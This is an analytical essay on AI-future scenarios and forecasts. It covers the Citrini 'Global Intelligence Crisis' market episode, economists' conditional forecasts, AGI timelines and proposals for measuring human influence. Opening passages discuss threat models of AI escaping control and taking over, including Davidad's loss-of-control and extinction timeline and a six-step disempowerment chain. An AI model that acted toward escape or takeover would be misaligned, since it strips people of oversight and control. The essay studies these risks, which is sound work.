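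Greenblatt and Davidson would also object that the loyal AI from Phase 1 could help people get through Phase 2. Mowshowitz doubts this because he expects many people to set up AI systems that act independently, whether or not any system escapes. He also argues that a society unable to agree on pausing AI development would find it even harder to restrict AI's use everywhere. This comparison is less convincing for narrow limits, because countries can ban AI from particular decisions without policing every use.

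Even on a fast path, the worst effects of losing control could come years after the loss itself. Mowshowitz quotes a researcher known as Davidad, who in early 2025 put an irrecoverable loss of control one to five years away but human extinction 10 to 20 years away, because robotics is difficult. People might live comfortably for a decade after their last chance to change course. A scenario that dates only the final disaster would leave out when that chance ended.

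### Detail makes a story convincing but less probable

Suppose a market-driven catastrophe requires six steps: AI becomes able to do most jobs, firms adopt it widely, people hand over decisions, institutions stop serving people, resistance fails, and nobody can reverse the result. If each step has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the probability of all six is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. At 90% per step it would be 53%, and at 60% it would be less than 5%.

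Adding a detail to a story can never make it more probable, but it often makes it more believable. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The second group gave a higher probability, even though its scenario could come true only if relations were suspended.

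Multiplying steps can also badly underestimate the total if someone estimates each step separately. The 80% must be the chance of each step given that the earlier ones have happened. If AI already makes most decisions in business and government, for instance, resistance is more likely to fail than it would be today.

The 26% also covers only one route to AI taking control. If a second, unrelated route had the same probability, the chance of at least one of them happening would be about 46%. Showing that the exact story in *AI 2027* is improbable therefore doesn't show that AI is unlikely to take control.

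### When a scenario changes what people do

In February 2026 Citrini Research, a small firm that analyses shares, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, written with Alap Shah. It is written as a look back from June 2028. According to Invezz's *Citrini research* (2026), unemployment in the scenario has reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38% from its October 2026 high.

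The crisis comes from a feedback loop in spending. Imagine ten companies whose workers spend all their wages at those ten companies. Each company pays 1,000 a year in wages. If one company replaces half its staff with AI, it saves 500 but loses only 50 in sales, because the other nine lose the rest. If all ten do the same, each saves 500 and loses 500 in sales. In Citrini's scenario, companies respond to falling sales by replacing more workers. The loop would weaken if owners spent their higher profits or the government supported people who lost their jobs.

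The Online Citizen's *Citrini Research warns of 2028 economic collapse driven by artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Citrini called its text a "thought experiment" and not a forecast. But DePorre (2026), in *'Global Intelligence Crisis' Takes the Market Down*, named the text as the main reason investors sold shares heavily on 23 February. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested more cautiously that a fictional story had perhaps helped push the market down for the first time. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* that the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal within days, arguing that the essay ignored basic economics.

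Share prices move for many reasons, and investors were already nervous about AI. The episode is fairly good evidence that a scenario can affect markets for a few days, but it doesn't show that any company changed its plans for AI. A frightening scenario could lead some companies to invest less because they expect weak sales, and others to automate faster because they fear that their rivals will.

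Scenarios can be hard to judge afterwards because people may act on them. If a government read Citrini's account, expanded unemployment benefits and avoided a crisis, the scenario would look wrong even though it had been useful. Jedlička's "social singularity" depends on the same effect on a much larger scale.

### Finding signs that tell scenarios apart

Scenarios are easiest to compare when they use the same variables and differ in only a few. Korinek and colleagues did this by running three sets of assumptions through one economic model. Rajan made a simpler comparison in a response to Citrini for Chicago Booth. In both of his scenarios, AI replaces many office workers. In one, a few AI companies dominate and charge high prices, so they keep most of the gains. In the other, many similar AI systems compete, so companies that use AI can cut their prices and expand, which creates jobs elsewhere.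 Rajan thinks current trends make the competitive scenario more likely.

Scenarios with similar names can differ greatly. Both CFG and GO-Science have a scenario called "Take-off", in which AI outperforms human experts by about 2029. But in CFG's version a Chinese company gives away some of its superintelligent models, while in GO-Science's version the United States controls access to the best systems. CFG's version would be much harder for any government to contain.

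Comparing scenarios also requires matching dates. A scenario in which AI replaces most office workers by 2030 is compatible with one in which half of them still have jobs in 2028. The two would conflict only if they gave different figures for the same year and used the same definition of replacement.

A sign is useful if it is much more likely in one scenario than in another. Suppose someone considers two scenarios equally probable, and a sign has a 60% chance of appearing in the first and a 20% chance in the second. If it appears, the first scenario becomes three times as probable as the second, or 75% against 25%. If the chances were 90% and 85%, seeing the sign would leave the scenarios almost equally probable, at about 51% against 49%.

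Spending on data centres is a weak sign by this standard. O'Reilly's *What If AI in 2026 and Beyond* contrasts a future in which AI transforms the whole economy with one in which it is a normal technology. Heavy investment is rational in the first, but in the second it resembles the overbuilding of fibre-optic networks in 1999. Investors could spend just as much in either case until they found out which one they were in. Other signs would be more informative:

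| Scenarios to tell apart | Sign to watch |
|---|---|
| AI transforms the economy, or is a normal technology | Whether customers' payments for AI cover the cost of the data centres |
| Rajan's dominant AI companies, or competing ones | How far the price of AI exceeds the cost of running it |
| GO-Science's "Augmented Growth", or "Transformation Economy" | How often staff change what AI proposes, and how many new jobs appear |
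| CFG's "Take-off", or "Plateau" | Whether AI research speeds up, measured by how long the same improvement takes |

CFG also compares its scenarios by the computing power used in each year's largest training run. This initially grows 2.5-fold a year in "Plateau" and 3.5-fold in "Take-off", and CFG then gradually lowers both rates. If each year's growth factor is 70% of the previous one in "Plateau" and 90% in "Take-off", computing power grows about fivefold over three years in the first and 31-fold in the second. After one year, it is only 40% higher in "Take-off", a difference outsiders might not be able to detect if companies kept their training runs secret. CFG warns that the relationship between computing power and capability isn't simple.

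The two scenarios hardest to tell apart would be a future in which loyal AI keeps people secure and the early decades of gradual disempowerment. Both could have rising incomes, safe AI systems and regular elections. They would differ in whether people could overrule a profitable or convenient system. For example, if a city voted to have human officials decide benefit claims again, the test would be whether officials were still deciding them five years later.

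## What forecasters expect and how well they have done

Most of these scenarios come without probabilities, so several research groups have asked economists, AI specialists and experienced forecasters for estimates. The questions are mostly about growth, jobs and when AI will match human abilities. Very few are about who makes decisions, so the answers are only indirect evidence on whether people will lose influence.

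### How a conditional forecast works

A conditional forecast estimates an outcome assuming that something else happens. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of how a Democratic election victory would affect the chances of a stock market crash. A forecaster can answer this without predicting who will win.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used this method to survey five groups between October 2025 and February 2026. They were 69 economists, 27 people from the AI industry, 25 AI policy researchers, 401 members of the American public and 38 superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions. Each respondent gave probabilities for three levels of AI ability in 2030:

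| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day | 38.6% |
| Moderate | Nearly all freelance software jobs that take five days, and driving a taxi anywhere a person can | 47.4% |
| Rapid | Most mental and physical tasks better than people, with robots that can help in any home or factory | 14.0% |

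Respondents then forecast the economy under each scenario. One question was about labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, which was about 62% in the United States in early 2026. For 2050, the median economist expected 59.2% after slow progress, 57.0% after moderate progress and 55.0% after rapid progress. Weighting each figure by its probability gives an overall forecast:

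0.386 × 59.2 + 0.474 × 57.0 + 0.140 × 55.0 = 57.6%

The median economist's direct overall forecast was 58.3%, compared with 57.6% from the formula. The two numbers differ partly because medians don't combine the way averages do. Suppose an economist thinks there is an 86% chance that participation will be 60% and a 14% chance that it will be 40%. Her average is 57.2%, but her median is 60% because she gives that outcome more than a 50% chance. The three medians in the formula may also come from three different economists, and those who consider rapid progress likely may expect different effects from it than the others do. The 57.6% is therefore only a rough check on whether the economists' answers are consistent.

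Participation falls even in the slow scenario, which Karger and colleagues attribute mostly to causes other than AI, such as an ageing population. They attribute the further fall of 4.2 percentage points in the rapid scenario, or roughly 10 million people, to AI. But the Congressional Budget Office, which makes projections for the US Congress, expects participation to remain at about 62% in 2050. The economists may expect ageing to matter more than the Office does, or their forecast for the slow scenario may already include some jobs lost to AI.

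The combined forecast depends little on how likely rapid progress is. If the probability of rapid progress doubled to 28% and the other two probabilities shrank in proportion, the forecast would fall only from 57.6% to about 57.2%. It would change much more if the economists were wrong about the effects of rapid progress.

### How uncertain the economists are

The economists were very unsure about labour force participation in the rapid scenario. The typical economist saw a 10% chance that the rate in 2050 would be below 45.5% and a 10% chance that it would be above 61.0%, which is close to today's rate. With the current population, a rate of 45.5% would mean about 45 million fewer people in the labour force.

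Karger and colleagues pooled all the economists' answers and found about a one in seven chance that labor force participation would fall below 45% if AI progressed rapidly. Rapid progress had a 14% chance, so the chance of both was about 2%. The median forecast does not show this small probability.

Lower labor force participation wouldn't always be a loss. The economists expected that a basic income of $1,000 a month would by itself reduce participation by two percentage points, partly because some people would choose to work less.

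Their other forecasts for the rapid scenario look like relative disempowerment. By 2050, the median economist expects workers' share of income to fall from about 55% to 45%, and the richest tenth of households to own 80% of all wealth, up from 71%. But the median economist also expects the typical household's inflation-adjusted income to rise from about $81,000 to $100,000, more than in the economists' overall forecast.

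Economists who agree about AI's abilities still disagree about its effects. Karger and colleagues found that about 80% of the variation in the growth forecasts for 2030 came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16% from disagreement about what would happen within a given scenario, and only 0.3% from disagreement about which scenario was likely. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI's effects depend largely on what happens after researchers invent it. However, some economists may picture excellent robots in the "rapid" scenario while others don't, so part of the 16% may be disagreement about AI's abilities.

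The survey also has weaknesses. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts and ended up with 121, including only two from their list of well-known economists. The respondents were younger and more often European than the economists invited, so the researchers gave some answers more weight to correct for this. The survey website displayed historical data prominently, which may have kept forecasts close to past trends.

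### Growth of 3.5% or 15%

The median economist's best guess is that the US economy will grow by 3.5% a year if AI progress is rapid. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, annual growth reaches about 15%. That figure is calculated from stated assumptions and is not a forecast, but both figures are for a future in which AI can do a great deal of office work, so the gap needs explaining.

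More than half of the 11.5-point gap comes from comparing different dates. The 3.5% is an average for 2045 to 2049, while the 15% is the rate at the end of a steep rise in the late 2020s. The extreme scenario's 32.4% gain in GDP by the start of 2030 equals about 8% annual growth over the previous five years, once the 2% expected without AI is included. The economists expected 3.3% for the same five years, which leaves a gap of less than five points.

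The survey could also miss an expected boom. It asked about the five years before 2030 and the five years before 2050, so an economist who expected 10% growth throughout the mid-2030s could have given the same answers as one who expected no boom.

The difference in how AI's abilities are defined makes the remaining gap harder to explain. The rapid scenario includes capable robots, whereas Korinek and colleagues assume AI takes over only cognitive work. This difference alone should make the economists' growth forecast higher, not lower. But the rapid scenario requires these abilities only by the end of 2030, so they might arrive after the five years in question.

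Different assumptions about adoption probably explain some of the rest. Karger and colleagues told respondents that the scenarios describe what AI can do, and that regulation, social norms or technical difficulties could delay its use. In the extreme scenario, by contrast, people and firms use AI for 30% of all tasks by 2030, mostly to replace workers. The surveyed economists expected AI to assist with 24% of working hours in 2030 if progress was rapid. The survey figure may leave out most of the automation that drives the extreme scenario, because a task that AI does alone takes up no working hours.

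Slow adoption is a weaker explanation for the late-2040s forecast. In the rapid scenario, very capable AI will have existed for almost 20 years by then, and the economists expect AI to assist with 62% of working hours, yet they still expect only 3.5% growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, describes their reasons. Some expect tasks that need people, or shortages of energy and chips, to hold back the rest of the economy. Others expect ageing, trade wars or political unrest to offset part of the gain.

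The AI specialists were more optimistic about growth. They expected 5.3% a year in the late 2040s after rapid progress, and typically put the chance of growth above 9.3% at 10%. So even they considered lasting growth of 15% unlikely.

### The chance that a scenario fits best

The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025 and will run for three years. Every month it surveys more than 300 experts (computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from the AI industry), along with superforecasters and members of the public. Surveying the same people repeatedly lets researchers track how their views change and eventually check whose forecasts were right.

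The panel's first report said that the average expert gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance. One problem critics found with this claim was that the survey asked which scenario would match reality best, so a scenario could be chosen even if much of its description was false. For example, if AI outperformed every software engineer but robots still struggled to wash dishes, the rapid scenario might be the closest match. The chance of the whole description coming true can't be higher than the chance that it fits best, and is probably much lower.

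The other problem was that the question asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in December 2030. Suppose one expert is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and the rest "moderate". Another thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both could answer 23%, although the first is certain that most of the panel will not choose "rapid". The institute accepted the criticism, and its report now says that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid".

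Karger and colleagues did ask for probabilities, so only the first problem affects their 14%. The Forecasting Research Institute calls this figure the chance of the scenario "materializing" near the start of its summary, but later correctly describes it as the chance that the scenario most closely matches the world.

The company Good Judgment made a similar complaint about a later survey, which asked superforecasters when AI would beat them at forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that the institute's blog post lost the nuance of the full report. Good Judgment promotes superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in how people read such results, but readers can check its complaint against the report.

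In February 2026 the panel answered a shorter version of the economic survey. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the median in the original sample. Recent AI progress may have changed economists' minds, or the panel may contain different kinds of economists. But both groups expected overall growth of 2.5% a year up to 2030.

### When forecasters expect human-level AI

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance and, on the same condition, expect it in 2047.

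The 2050 forecast is therefore also conditional. Multiplying 80% by 50% gives only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. If the overall chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50% in about 2057 or 2058. These figures are approximate because they again combine medians.

Under this definition, an AI system counts as AGI only if, in every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Firms could replace most of their office staff long before any system qualified as AGI, because a system that fails at even one occupation does not count.

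But the definition allows AGI to cost up to five times as much as a person doing the same work. At that price, few firms would have reason to replace anyone. FutureSearch, a forecasting start-up, uses a definition more relevant to market competition, under which AI can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people.

FutureSearch reports that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, moved their forecast dates later during 2025 and then earlier again in early 2026, after rapid progress at Anthropic.

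The panel also came to expect more from AI. Its members rate technologies on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which electricity is level 8, agriculture is level 9 and the rise of humans is level 10. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The experts now give an 11% chance that AI will reach level 10.

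### Forecasts of what AI can do have mostly been too low

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI predictions, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and that company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic.

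Some of the errors were large. Todd expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, but AI scored 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

Forecasts over shorter periods have sometimes been quite accurate. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared the median forecasts in a survey about 2025 with the results. The forecasters expected the best model to score 40% on FrontierMath, a maths test, and it scored 40.7%. They expected a best score of 60% on a test of simple computer tasks, where the result was 72.6%, and their forecast for a cybersecurity test was 20 points too low. Large errors are less likely over one year than over several, and these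 forecasters may have followed AI more closely than most.

Even short-term forecasts can become outdated quickly. In April 2026 the panel predicted how long a software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year. Task length was measured by the time a human expert would need. The record was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR estimated that a new Anthropic model had reached just over three hours.

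Company leaders, by contrast, have overestimated the pace of progress. By August 2026, the anonymous AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had judged five prominent predictions and found only one correct, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The failures included predictions that AI would write 90% of code and that AI agents would join the workforce, both by the end of 2025. The sample is tiny, and the site deliberately collects the most attention-grabbing claims.

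A forecast that misses its deadline can still be useful. Todd suggests that when a company leader says something will happen in six months, people should expect it in six to 18 months. The prediction about code fits this rule fairly well, since it had come true at many companies by September 2026.

### Why that record says little about social effects

These results mostly concern test scores, technical abilities and revenue. An AI company's revenue measures how much customers pay for AI, but not whether those customers laid anyone off or stopped making their own decisions.

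In 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton argued that hospitals should stop training radiologists because within five years AI would read scans better than they did. The AI Forecast Ledger counts this prediction as a failure, since radiologists have not become obsolete. One case proves little, but it suggests that people can underestimate how well AI will do on tests and still overestimate how soon it will replace workers.

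Forecasters who underestimated AI's abilities should give rapid progress a higher probability. As in the participation example, this hardly changes the median forecast, because the economists expect moderate effects even from rapid progress. Evidence that they were wrong about those effects would matter much more, but nobody can test that yet.

Forecasts of unemployment should provide a clearer test by the end of 2030. Karger and colleagues cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who suggested in 2025 that AI could push US unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. The median economist expects only 6% in 2030, even if AI progresses rapidly.

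Workers' share of income could provide an earlier sign. The economists expected it to fall from about 55.5% in 2025 to 54.3% in 2030, or to 52% if AI progressed rapidly. Axios reported 53% for mid-2026, which is already below the overall forecast of 54.3% for 2030. If the two sources measure the share the same way, it is falling much faster than the economists expected.

Nobody will ever be able to score most conditional forecasts, because only one of the three scenarios can fit 2030 best. If the moderate scenario fits best, nobody will learn whether the forecasts for rapid progress were right. According to Alexander, specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. It is not yet known whether they can also make good conditional forecasts.

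### Questions about human influence

No panel has yet measured the loss of human influence well. The Forecasting Research Institute came closest by asking how AI would affect people's ability to make difficult decisions over the next 20 years. Among the experts, 58% expected this ability to improve. Among the public, 37% expected it to improve and 39% expected it to get worse. The question is an imperfect measure of influence because someone could make better decisions with AI's advice and still have fewer decisions to make.

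The economic measures can also miss a loss of influence, since a buyer who approves every order an AI proposes without reading it still counts as employed. They can exaggerate the loss too. Someone who retires early on investment income leaves the labour force but may still have a vote, shares and time for politics.

Better questions would ask about things that people can observe by a fixed date:

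| What it would measure | Possible question | How to find the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whether staff still use their judgement | What share of planted wrong recommendations will loan officers at large banks reject in 2030? | Yearly tests by a bank regulator |
| Whether people could work without AI | What share of its normal cases will a national tax office process on a day without AI in 2032? | The office's own records |
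| How much households delegate | What share of online spending in 2030 will AI agents make without the buyer confirming each purchase? | Reports from payment companies |
| Whether a government depends on its people | What share of its revenue will come from taxes on wages in 2040? | Public accounts |
| Whether people can take decisions back | If a country restores human decisions on benefit claims, will officials still be making them five years later? | An independent audit |

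Only the question about taxes could be answered with data that governments already publish. For the others, regulators or companies would need to start collecting data. A bank that knew the test date could also tell its staff to be especially careful that week. Wage taxes are an imperfect measure too, since a government might cut them for reasons unrelated to AI.

Forecasters could answer these questions under different assumptions about AI's abilities and how widely it is used. A survey might ask what share of planted errors loan officers would catch if AI prepared 30% of loan decisions, and then if it prepared 90%. It could be modeled on a pilot study in which METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters what would happen to society if AI research suddenly accelerated.

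Forecasts about 2050 can't be scored for decades, so a panel would also need questions that resolve within a year or two. If a tax office worked for one day without AI in 2027 and published the result, forecasters could predict the result of a repeat in 2028, and the panel could begin to learn which of them forecast well.
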